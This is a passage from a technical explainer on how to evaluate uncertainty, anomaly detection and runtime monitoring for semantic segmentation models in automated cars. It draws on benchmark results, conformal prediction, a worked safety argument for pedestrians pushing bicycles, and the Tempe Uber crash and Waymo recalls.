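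Like mean IoU, the ECE is a poor measure of performance on any one pedestrian. If a network misses the distant adult of 1,200 pixels with complete confidence, the ECE rises by at most 0.0006.

Calibration also differs from accuracy, and from the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that tests street-scene models under difficult conditions. One model had an ECE of only 1.7% although its mean IoU was 44.9%. An ensemble had an ECE of 52.7%, yet it assigned higher confidence to a correct pixel than to a wrong one 92.5% of the time, slightly more often than the winning model did. For a monitor that raises an alarm when confidence falls below a threshold, ranking correct pixels above wrong ones matters more than calibration.

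Even the winner's ranking left many errors undetected. A threshold that kept 95% of its correct labels also kept 39% of its wrong ones.

### Poor visibility and unfamiliar objects

Low confidence can have two causes. Fog, darkness or blur may hide the information needed to choose a label, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Or the training data may contain too few similar examples, which they call epistemic uncertainty. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

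A developer can try to separate the two by training several networks and comparing their outputs. Entropy, written $\mathbb{H}$, measures how spread out a set of class probabilities is. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{H}[\text{average prediction}]=\text{average }\mathbb{H}\text{ of each network}+\text{disagreement}$$

The first part on the right stands for aleatoric uncertainty and the second for epistemic. Here are three made-up pixels, two networks and two possible classes, road and car:

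| Pixel | Network 1 (road, car) | Network 2 (road, car) | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch hidden by fog | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mattress, networks differ | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Mattress, both wrong | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Total entropy can't distinguish the first two rows, and nothing in the last row would raise an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reports that the two kinds of uncertainty are strongly correlated in many practical settings, so they are rarely as easy to separate as they are here.

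### What the benchmarks count as an anomaly

The main benchmarks treat an object as an anomaly if it belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. They differ in where the object is and how it got into the picture.

- Lost and Found contains real photographs of small obstacles on the road. A filtered version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, has 1,043 test images with 1,709 objects from seven categories, taken under conditions like those of Cityscapes.
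- Fishyscapes has one part with objects pasted into street scenes and another with real images from Lost and Found.
- SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC) has an AnomalyTrack, with larger objects anywhere in the scene, and an ObstacleTrack, with small ones on the road. The ObstacleTrack has 327 test images and 388 objects, some at night or in snow.
- The BRAVO challenge combines SMIYC with the bad-weather images of ACDC and with altered Cityscapes images. The alterations include raindrops on the lens, light flares, unusual road textures and 26 kinds of inserted object.

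Most methods give every pixel an anomaly score, and the evaluator tries many thresholds. Average precision (AP), or area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the scores rank anomalous pixels above ordinary ones. FPR95, where lower is better, is the share of ordinary pixels that the method flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous pixels.

Because both measures count pixels, a method can miss several small objects and still score well. SMIYC therefore also scores whole objects, using an IoU that leaves out the pixels of neighbouring objects, much like the fair IoU of Brüggemann and colleagues. An object counts as detected if this IoU exceeds a threshold, and a predicted region counts as a false positive if too little of it lies on real anomalies. The F1 score combines missed objects and false positives, and is averaged over several thresholds.

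Ranking methods by object score can reverse their order by pixel score. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA has the best AP on the ObstacleTrack (95.1%) but an F1 of only 57.4%. A method that scores whole segments from SAM has an AP of 92.0% and the best F1, 78.4%. The object score is closer to what an assessor needs, but SMIYC discards predicted regions below 50 pixels and evaluates the ObstacleTrack only on the road, so the car needs another way to locate the road.

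The BRAVO index combines two scores, one for accuracy and confidence on ordinary pixels and one for detecting unknown objects. It is their harmonic mean, so it stays low if either score is low. The 2024 winner scored 69.8 on the first and 88.1 on the second, for an index of 77.9.

### From softmax scores to pasted outliers

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the highest softmax value. It did poorly on both road benchmarks in the results from Shoeb and colleagues. Those results are now mainly of historical interest.

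| Method | Approach | ObstacleTrack AP (%) | ObstacleTrack FPR95 (%) | LostAndFound-NoKnown AP (%) | LostAndFound-NoKnown FPR95 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | Confidence | 15.7 | 16.6 | 30.1 | 33.2 |
| MC dropout | Random parts of one network off | 4.9 | 50.3 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| Ensemble | Several networks | 1.1 | 77.2 | 2.9 | 82.0 |
| Maximized Entropy | Pasted outliers | 85.1 | 0.75 | 77.9 | 9.7 |
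| RbA | Masks and pasted outliers | 95.1 | 0.08 | 79.3 | 22.6 |
| PixOOD | Foundation-model features | 88.9 | 0.30 | 85.1 | 4.5 |

Using the highest raw score instead of softmax keeps the information that separated the mattress from the car. In a test of one network, this gave an AP of 60.2% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, compared with 36.9% for softmax entropy. On the ObstacleTrack, the survey lists 42.73% for both methods. This may be a copying error, since their object-level scores differ clearly.

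The ensemble results in the table are so bad that they may reflect those particular networks more than ensembles in general. Smith and Ferrie compared 39 configurations built on Mask2Former and found that a single network is adequate for some uses. Ensembles helped a lot in some conditions, but results varied so much between datasets and encoders that a developer can't assume one will help. Treating earlier video frames as extra ensemble members was often not worthwhile.

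Outlier exposure improved detection the most. Developers paste objects from general photo datasets into street images and train the model to spread its probabilities across classes for those objects. In the survey's own test, this raised AP from 42.7% to 81.5% on the ObstacleTrack. The model's mean IoU on Cityscapes fell by about two points, so better detection of rare objects may make segmentation of ordinary road users less accurate.

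Pasting objects into training images also makes it unclear which test objects are unknown to the model. If the pasted objects include dogs, finding a dog on the road doesn't show that the model would find a mattress. An assessor should therefore ask for the list of pasted objects and compare it with the test set.

### Scores based on masks

Because Mask2Former labels whole masks, a pixel on an unknown object may fall inside no convincing mask at all. RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this:

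$$\text{score}=-\sum_k\tanh\Big(\sum_i p_i(k)\,m_i\Big)$$

Here $m_i$ is how strongly query $i$'s mask covers the pixel, and $p_i(k)$ is the probability of class $k$ for that mask. A pixel fully inside a mask with a 98% probability of being road scores −0.75. If the mattress pixel has a total of 0.1 for one class and nothing for the others, it scores −0.10. The higher score means the pixel is more anomalous.

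In Vu and colleagues' results, the mask design improved detection of unknown objects but made wrong labels on ordinary pixels harder to detect. With the same encoder, replacing a simple decoder with Mask2Former's lowered FPR95 for unknown objects from 15.3% to 4.5%. But on ordinary pixels, a threshold that kept 95% of correct labels also kept 64% of wrong ones, up from 38% with the simple decoder. A developer may therefore need one score for unknown objects, such as fallen loads, and another for doubtful labels on known ones, such as a pedestrian's shins.

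### Foundation models as monitors

Foundation models are trained broadly, so their features can separate a mattress from a car even if the street-scene model's features don't. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses two frozen encoders trained without labels. It fits density models to the features of the 19 Cityscapes classes and scores a location as anomalous if its features would be rare under all of these models. The method doesn't need training images with outlier objects pasted in.

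SAM 3 then divides the image into segments, and SAFe averages the scores within each. Finally, SAM 3 searches for "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and SAFe gives those regions the lowest anomaly score in the image. This removes many false alarms, but it could also erase a real obstacle, such as a fallen tree, which counts as vegetation. This may have happened on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, where the step raised FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0%, although AP improved.

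In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) prompt SAM 2 to segment the road, using three fixed points in the lower part of the image, where the road should be. They treat areas within the road that don't look like road as possible obstacles. Manhole covers, lane markings and road edges are typical false alarms, so a second network estimates depth and the method drops regions level with the surrounding road.

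This has the advantage that nobody has to define what an obstacle looks like. But the depth check could also discard a flat plank. Varghese and colleagues warn that an obstacle close to the car can lie under one of the fixed points. SAM 2 may then treat the obstacle as part of the road.

### The best results in late 2026

Delić and colleagues compared SAFe with earlier methods in September 2026. The table lists the strongest.

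| Method | ObstacleTrack AP (%) | ObstacleTrack FPR95 (%) | AnomalyTrack AP (%) | AnomalyTrack FPR95 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFe | 95.5 | 0.04 | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.1 | 94.5 | 4.6 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 0.1 | 95.6 | 4.7 |
| UNO | 93.2 | 0.2 | 96.3 | 2.0 |

SAFe leads on small road obstacles, and UNO, a mask-based method from 2024, still leads on the AnomalyTrack. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes close to UNO there without retraining, with an AP of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9%. On Fishyscapes, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 95.3% for pasted objects and 93.1% for real ones, compared with 26.8% and 40.3% for maximum softmax.

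*Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) reports an AP of 89.7% for detecting unknown objects in BRAVO, compared with 81.7% for the 2024 winner. The challenge had already shown that training on more street-scene datasets didn't help. The best entry trained this way had an index of 62.6. UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) added a track for models trained only on synthetic images.

Detecting unknown objects remains difficult, even though these benchmarks are nearly saturated. SAFe's AP on the ObstacleTrack images is 41.7% when it must outline each unknown object separately. On ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark, its AP for general road anomalies in still images is 58.8% after training on ISSU's own data but only 32.1% after training on Cityscapes. With the same change in training data, RbA's FPR95 on these images rises from 3.9% to 80.7%. A monitor moved to a different camera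 and country could therefore flag most of the scene.

SAFe is also still too slow to give warnings during a drive. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time. It could, however, help select unusual images from recorded drives.

### Checking whole segments with MetaSeg

To find doubtful labels on familiar objects, a monitor can examine each segment the model predicts, such as the patch labelled "rider" on the walker's shins. MetaSeg describes a segment by its size, shape and average uncertainty. One uncertainty measure is the margin between the two highest softmax values, which is 0.67 − 0.24 = 0.43 for the shin pixel in the first worked example.

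*Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) describes two simple statistical models that use these measurements. One predicts whether a segment is false, meaning that it doesn't overlap the true class at all (IoU = 0). The other predicts the segment's IoU. Both models need labelled images for training, but not when they run in the car.

In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (2018), the first model was right for up to 81.9% of segments. The predicted IoU had a typical error of about 0.13, so if the prediction is 0.6, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.35 and 0.85. These predictions are precise enough to flag suspicious segments but not to certify good ones.

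Much of this success comes from segment size. *Uncertainty Measures and Prediction Quality Rating* (2019) found that a measure of relative segment size alone classified 77.3% of segments correctly, only 2.3 percentage points less than all the measurements together. Small segments are more often false, but a distant pedestrian also appears as a small segment. Using MetaSeg to delete doubtful segments may therefore remove real pedestrians from the segmentation, so it is safer to use it only to make the car more cautious.

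A later version, *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019), follows each segment over several frames and also uses its history to estimate reliability. Another, *MetaErr* (2026), trains a second model to predict the IoU for a new image.

MetaSeg can only flag segments that the model has predicted. If the model labels a pedestrian entirely as road, there is no "person" segment to examine, and the large road segment around the pedestrian still has an IoU close to 1.

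### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a developer wants a rate of 90% and has one labelled pixel from each of 99 calibration images. For each pixel, the developer computes one minus the softmax value of the true class, then sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that result is 0.8, the set for a new pixel includes every class with a softmax value of at least 0.2. The shin pixel gets the set {person, rider}, which leaves out bicycle because its softmax value is 0.09.

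With $\alpha=0.1$, the guarantee for a new pixel with true label $Y$ and set $C$ is

$$P(Y\in C)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, if the calibration and driving data are exchangeable. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines data as exchangeable if reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. In practice, it must be impossible to tell from an example whether it came from the calibration set or the later drive.

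The guarantee is an average over everything random, including the choice of calibration images. With 99 calibration images, a particular threshold's true coverage is typically within about three points of 90%. The guarantee also does not apply to each group separately. If people pushing bicycles make up 1% of cases, the sets could omit the right label for all of them while overall coverage stays at 90%. For the mattress, coverage is always zero, because no set of Cityscapes classes contains its true label.

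The coverage guarantee is an average over all drives, so it can hold even when coverage in snow is poor. If snow falls on 5% of drives and appears in 5% of the calibration images, coverage could be 92% in clear weather and 52% in snow, and the average would still be 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%. If the developer calibrated only in summer, snowy images are not exchangeable with the calibration images, and there is no guarantee. The same applies in a new city where more people push bicycles. The calculation does not detect such changes, and recalibration requires new labelled images.

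Two million pixels from one photograph share the same light, street and people, so they can't be treated as two million independent examples. The same is true of consecutive video frames. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024), whose method needs only a model's softmax values, describes guarantees for real-time video as a major open challenge and suggests separate guarantees for priority classes such as pedestrians. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) produces a set of possible outlines for an object. It proves that at least one will reach a target IoU with the chosen probability, but only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity.

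A related approach withholds doubtful labels. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* tested it on video from Lisbon, with a separate uncertainty threshold for each predicted class. With a target error of 1%, the reported error on accepted obstacle pixels was 0.6% for SegFormer, 37% for a DINOv2 model and 65% for Mask2Former, even though the calibration and test images came from the same city. The 37% is hard to reconcile with the 84% precision listed for the same model and class, which implies an error of at most about 24%, so the study may define error differently in the two places.

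Mask2Former's epistemic uncertainty may explain its result. It averaged 0.2218 on correct pixels and 0.2235 on wrong ones, so a threshold on that score could hardly separate them. An assessor should ask for the measured error of each class on new data, whatever the target was.

### The cost of false alarms

At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of frames, it raises 36 false alarms an hour before any filtering over time. If the car meets a real unknown obstacle once in 100 hours, the monitor raises about 3,600 false alarms for each real obstacle.

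The benchmarks' FPR95 doesn't show this rate, because it counts pixels. In a frame with 600,000 road pixels, an FPR95 of 0.04% means 240 falsely flagged pixels on average. One monitor could reach that average by flagging a 240-pixel phantom object in every frame. Another could reach it by flagging a 240,000-pixel object in every thousandth frame, and it would raise a thousand times fewer alarms.

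A common remedy is to wait for alarms in three consecutive frames. This would cut false alarms to one in about 28,000 hours if they were independent from frame to frame, but a manhole cover stays in view across frames. If each cover triggers the monitor for ten consecutive frames, the 36 alarms come from three or four covers an hour, and every one of those covers still passes the filter. The filter also delays every real warning by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres. For this kind of false alarm, a check on the object itself, such as the depth comparison by Varghese and colleagues, is more useful.

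Developers also have to choose the alarm threshold in advance. SMIYC picks the best one for each method using the test labels, and Shoeb and colleagues point out that developers rarely have enough labelled unknown objects to do the same. Some methods work well only in a narrow range of thresholds, so they could perform much worse in a car than on the benchmark.

### Slowing, stopping or using another sensor

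Shoeb and colleagues report that there is little research on how anomaly alarms should affect a car's planning. They note that an animal on the road calls for a different response from lost cargo. The choice of response depends on how reliable the alarm is and how far the car is from the object.

Slowing down has little downside and is easy to reverse. On a slippery road, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the required detection distance from 45 to 22 metres, according to the braking formula of Feifel and colleagues. A full stop makes sense if something blocks the lane, but stopping on a fast road for a manhole cover could cause a rear-end collision. At 36 false alarms an hour, a car that stopped for each one would be unusable and probably dangerous.

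Another sensor can often resolve the doubt. Lidar can detect whether something rises above the road without identifying it. If the check takes half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time, so it should start slowing while it waits. It can then stop, steer around the object or speed up again, depending on the result. Test data for such checks are scarcer than for cameras. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) analyses five image datasets for anomaly segmentation but only one 3D dataset.

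An alarm can also come from doubt between known classes, such as person and rider. The car can then plan for both possible movements and keep the object's earlier positions, which the system in Tempe discarded. If much of the image is doubtful for many frames, as in heavy snow, the car has no single object to check and may be outside its operational design domain. It should slow down and find a safe place to stop.

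### When the monitor and the model fail together

A monitor that uses the segmentation model's own features shares the model's blind spots. If a pedestrian's dark coat produces almost the same features as wet asphalt, the model labels the pedestrian as road with high confidence, and both the entropy and the anomaly score stay low. A second stage can't always correct the error. Shoeb and colleagues describe methods that use an existing anomaly map to choose where to prompt SAM. If the first network misses an object, these methods never prompt SAM for it.

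A separate network helps only to the extent that its failures differ from those of the segmentation network. Networks often fail together, and so do even different sensors. For example, glare that overexposes the camera affects every monitor that uses the same image.

Suppose a model misses 1% of pedestrians, and the monitor catches 90% of the errors in a sample that the developer collected in daylight. If the monitor caught 90% of misses in all conditions, 0.1% of pedestrians would remain undetected. But if half of the misses happen at night, and the monitor catches only 10% of those, it catches half of all misses (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%). Then 0.5% of pedestrians remain undetected, five times the estimate.

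An overall detection score hides this because it includes many cases the model gets right without the monitor. A more useful test is to collect the cases where the model missed a person, sort them by braking zone and conditions such as darkness, and count how many the monitor flagged while the car still had room to stop.

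## Using explanations in a safety argument

A developer who has heatmaps, slices, failure bounds and monitor tests still has to combine them into one argument. The example below does this for the case of the person pushing a bicycle in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Its test results are invented.

### The argument for one pedestrian

The main claim is that the car hits people pushing bicycles across its lane no more often than the assessor has accepted. The claim applies only within an operational design domain (ODD) of city streets, dry or wet, by day or under street lighting, without snow or fog.

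The camera model has to mark a pedestrian as an obstacle by the time the car is 45 metres away, the stopping distance on a slippery road. The system examines 12 images taken between 62 and 45 metres, and the encounter counts as a failure if the model marks the pedestrian in fewer than six of them. The developer wants to show that fewer than 1% of encounters are failures.

The argument assumes that the planner yields to people, riders and bicycles alike, and that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes. A walker given any of those three labels therefore counts as detected, while one labelled "road" or "pole" counts as missed.

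| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A label by 45 metres is early enough to stop | Braking calculation, track tests | Less friction than assumed, or a planner that discards an object's history |
| The test encounters resemble the ODD | Sampling plan, counts for each condition | Few encounters at night, or all from one city |
| The ground truth is right | People recheck a random sample | Labellers overlook the same dark figures as the model |
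| The model fails in fewer than 1% of encounters | 300 encounters with different people, no failures | Many encounters share a street and an evening |
| No group of these people has a much higher rate | Slice search, explanations, edited images | A cause nobody thought of, or an unfaithful explanation |
| Other parts of the car catch most remaining misses | Lidar and monitor tests on encounters the model failed | They fail in the same encounters |
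| The car runs the version that the developer tested | Release records | Later retraining |

### When the label depends on the bicycle

Suppose the developer runs context grid saliency on 200 walkers whom the model correctly labelled as person, and for most of them the search keeps part of the bicycle. The person label then seems to depend on the bicycle. In earlier examples the bicycle led the model to the wrong label. This dependence is harder to notice because the bicycle supports the correct label and nothing has failed yet.

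A parked car, or the walker's own body, can hide the bicycle from the camera. The explanation is therefore a reason to doubt the sub-claim that no group has a much higher failure rate, and the developer has to address that doubt.

| Step | Result | What the explanation contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the bicycle from the 200 images | Model misses 24 walkers, but only 2 when the developer removes a litter bin instead | The idea of what to remove |
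| Define a slice with less than a quarter of the bicycle visible | 9 of the 300 test encounters, no failures | The definition |
| Record 200 new encounters of this kind | 16 failures (8%) | Nothing further |
| Add training images and retrain | A new version of the model | The kind of images to collect |
| Test the new version on 300 fresh encounters in the slice | 3 failures (1%) | Nothing further |
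| Repeat the general test on 300 fresh encounters | No failures | Nothing |
| Replay the 16 old failures through a lidar check | Lidar finds 14 of the walkers in time | A reason to check these cases |

The developer could have dismissed this doubt if removing the bicycle had made no more difference than removing the bin. The 24 missed walkers confirm the dependence, but the 12% figure comes from edited images, so it is not a failure rate for the road.

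The original test included only nine encounters with hidden bicycles. The model failed in none of them, but this shows only that its failure rate in such encounters is below 28%, at 95% confidence. The 16 later failures don't contradict the overall claim. If hidden bicycles make up 3% of encounters, an 8% failure rate on them adds 0.03 × 8 = 0.24 percentage points to the overall failure rate. An assessor who looked only at the overall rate could accept a model that fails for about one in twelve people whose bicycle is hidden.

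After retraining, 3 failures in 300 encounters are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.6% in the slice. For a fleet that meets 100,000 people pushing bicycles a year, 3,000 of them with hidden bicycles, that rate would mean up to 78 failures a year in the slice. The general test is consistent with up to 1,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the size of the general test rather than from the weakness that the explanation revealed. Lowering the general test's upper limit from 1,000 to 100 would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

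Lidar missed 2 of the 16 failures, but its true miss rate could be as high as a third, and all 16 cases come from the old model and a single slice. The developer therefore can't assume that lidar will catch seven eighths of these failures. The developer could limit the car to 30 km/h beside rows of parked cars, which shortens the required distance to 22 metres. An assessor might accept the car with that restriction and list the 1% bound as a remaining risk that the lidar evidence doesn't yet cover.

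The heatmaps were a source of useful ideas at several points, but none of the failure rates came from them. Calculating a failure rate requires counts of both failures and encounters, sampled as they occur on the road, and a heatmap doesn't provide these counts. A model could rely on the bicycle in every image and never fail because the bicycle is always visible. Even very convincing heatmaps, showing that a model relies entirely on the person's body, could come from a model that misses one person in twenty in the dark.

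### Whether the model itself has to be interpretable

Feifel argues in his dissertation that inherent interpretability makes a safety argument possible. If nobody knows why a network detects or misses a pedestrian, engineers can't remove the cause of an error or produce evidence that they have removed it. He acknowledges that existing safety standards don't require interpretability, but sees support for his view in DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. Under DO-178C, developers break requirements into smaller ones and trace each to the code that fulfils it. They can't do this for an ordinary network because its behaviour depends on learned parameters. Feifel therefore proposes designing networks with distinct parts, such as prototypes, each with its own requirement.

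This would make the design easier to review. But the parameters inside each part are learned, so an assessor can trace a requirement to the prototype layer and still not know whether the layer recognises pedestrians.

Feifel also draws a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that pedestrian detection is acceptably safe to operate. One branch covers the detection of clearly visible pedestrians, and others cover interpretability and the step from synthetic to real images. Feifel marks robustness and uncertainty as unresolved. The argument is weakest in the interpretability branch, where Feifel infers a lower risk of failure from well-separated features. Training rewards this separation, but it doesn't establish how many people the network misses.

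He even counts a lack of interpretability as a functional insufficiency, alongside a lack of robustness. That seems wrong under ISO 21448, where an insufficiency is something that can lead to harm. A network that finds every pedestrian causes no harm by being opaque, but its opacity makes it hard for engineers to tell that it will keep finding them.

Feifel opens with an example in which he adds speckled noise to an image and a conventional detector then misses a pedestrian directly in front of the car. His body-part network still finds the pedestrian in a noisy image, but it also had different training data, so the example can't show that interpretability caused the better result.

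Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that no explanation added to a black box can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the black box. She concluded that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable to begin with, and she disputed that these must be less accurate. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records, where a short list of rules can perform as well as a complex model. A camera image has no ready-made features like these. Rudin's group has built prototype networks for images, but Feifel had trouble telling his own four pedestrian prototypes apart.

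A more modest view is that explanations mainly help engineers find faults. The best argument for it is that engineers can test a suspected fault without trusting the explanation that suggested it. In the worked example, the edited images and the new encounters would be equally good evidence if the idea had come from a guess. A reassuring explanation gives engineers no suspected fault to test, so if it is wrong, the fault stays in the car. Wrong explanations can also do damage when engineers use them to find faults, because engineers may spend months on a harmless cue and miss the real one.

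Kuznietsov and colleagues see a larger role for explanations, describing them as essential for meeting the requirements of trustworthy AI, including audits and questions of liability, but not sufficient to make a system trustworthy. Most of the evidence for current methods favours the modest view. Researchers have repeatedly used explanations to find cues that later tests confirmed, but nobody has shown that models with good explanations fail less often on the road.

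### Crash records as evidence

Others would base the safety argument mainly on measured road performance. A crash record covers the sensors, planner and brakes together, includes situations that nobody thought to test, and doesn't depend on whether a heatmap is faithful. It also directly counts injuries, which the public cares about.

The strongest current example is Waymo's own comparison, which Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The size of the gap depends partly on which drivers and roads Waymo treats as comparable, so an assessor would want outside researchers to repeat the calculation.

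A reduction this large is good evidence about injuries on the roads where Waymo drives, but weaker evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the US average, so 270 million miles would fall slightly short even if there were no deaths.

The result doesn't transfer to a new component. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, so its cars could have a good record despite a mediocre camera model. If Waymo replaced that model, the 270 million miles would be evidence only about the old combination. Another company that bought the same model for a car without lidar could claim even less. People pushing bicycles are also a small part of traffic, so the overall record could look good even if the failure rate for them were high.

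A developer of a new component therefore has to combine weaker kinds of evidence. The German research project KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") set out to do this for pedestrian detection. According to Feifel, the economics ministry funded the consortium, which tried to build an argument based on ISO 21448. In a 2021 paper on the project's approach, Michael Mock and colleagues wrote that such an argument needs a complete method for organising the dependencies between specifications, data, training, safety measures, metrics and risk analysis. This advice is sensible because most of the doubts in the worked example concern connections between pieces of evidence. However, such a method doesn't settle how much weight each piece deserves. Feifel, who defended his dissertation in December 2025, still saw no widely accepted safety argument for automated driving.

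### What the Tempe records revealed

The NTSB investigated the 2018 Uber crash using the system's log of how it classified the woman with the bicycle and what path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Recorded class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
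| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

The system never predicted that the woman would cross. After each change of class except the last, it had no history to use and predicted that she was standing still. When the class stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would.

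The system planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

The system also used cameras to classify objects, but the NTSB's timeline lists no camera classification, so it provides no evidence that a segmentation model was at fault. In the car's forward video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, her shoes first, then the wheel rims. The car was then about 38 metres away, slightly less than the 42 metres it needed to stop within its own braking limits. Investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see considerably better there than a similar video from a second camera suggested. The footage is therefore a poor guide to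 what a good camera model could have done.

The Tempe crash is evidence against the view that interpretability makes a system safe. People could read the system's classes and predicted paths, and had written the rule that discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, but this didn't prevent the crash. The readability was essential afterwards, because it let investigators trace the failure step by step without a heatmap. The system also reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, which fits the description in ISO 21448 of harm without a malfunction.

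The crash is equally a problem for safety arguments based on driving records. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. At 11.2 miles per lap, that is roughly 560,000 miles, or 0.2% of the 275 million needed to support a claim about deaths. Pedestrians were also rare on that stretch of road. A count after the crash found 66 in a day, and a nearby concert probably raised that number. A test with people pushing bicycles across the road outside crosswalks would have been far more informative than another thousand laps.

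A simple independent safeguard might have done more to protect the woman than any explanation. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movement and found that its braking system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are optimistic.

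Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported. That is encouraging, but engineers had made the changes with this crash in mind, so crossings they had not studied would be a better test.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. The Executive Brief's *Waymo recalls 3,871 freeway robotaxis after missing construction zone closure warnings* lists six events in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

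Quartz (2026) reported two possible causes: the system failed to detect closure signs, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. These call for different evidence. If a car missed the sign, a heatmap or an edited image might help explain why. If it recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, the perception model may have worked correctly, and the cause is how the planner weighed the risks. The published recall documents and news reports contain no log like the one from Tempe, so outsiders can't tell which explanation fits which event and have no grounds for blaming a segmentation model.

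*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes the planned remedy as new operating procedures and software that would avoid construction zones and recognise when the car was already in one. The recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) records that Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June.

The problem came back, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another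 that tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic.

Waymo then filed two more recalls. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that one followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals.

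Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, so these events don't appear in a count of injury crashes. Waymo's 82% reduction could therefore be correct even if its cars kept driving into areas where people work on the road. An assessor needs to see such events separately, which the safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are meant to ensure.

The June recall also shows why a developer has to repeat the test after a fix. An engineer can find a real cause, correct it, and still leave another way for the same problem to occur. The public record doesn't show whether that happened here or whether the first fix was too weak.

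### Engineers, assessors, investigators and passengers

Engineers, assessors and investigators need different things from an explanation. An engineer looking for a fault can use a rough heatmap, even one that is often wrong, if it leads to a quick test. An assessor needs evidence for a claim about many encounters and an account of how the developer chose the examples. An investigator needs to know what happened in one event, so the car has to store its sensor data, outputs and software version. Without the camera images, nobody can compute a heatmap later.

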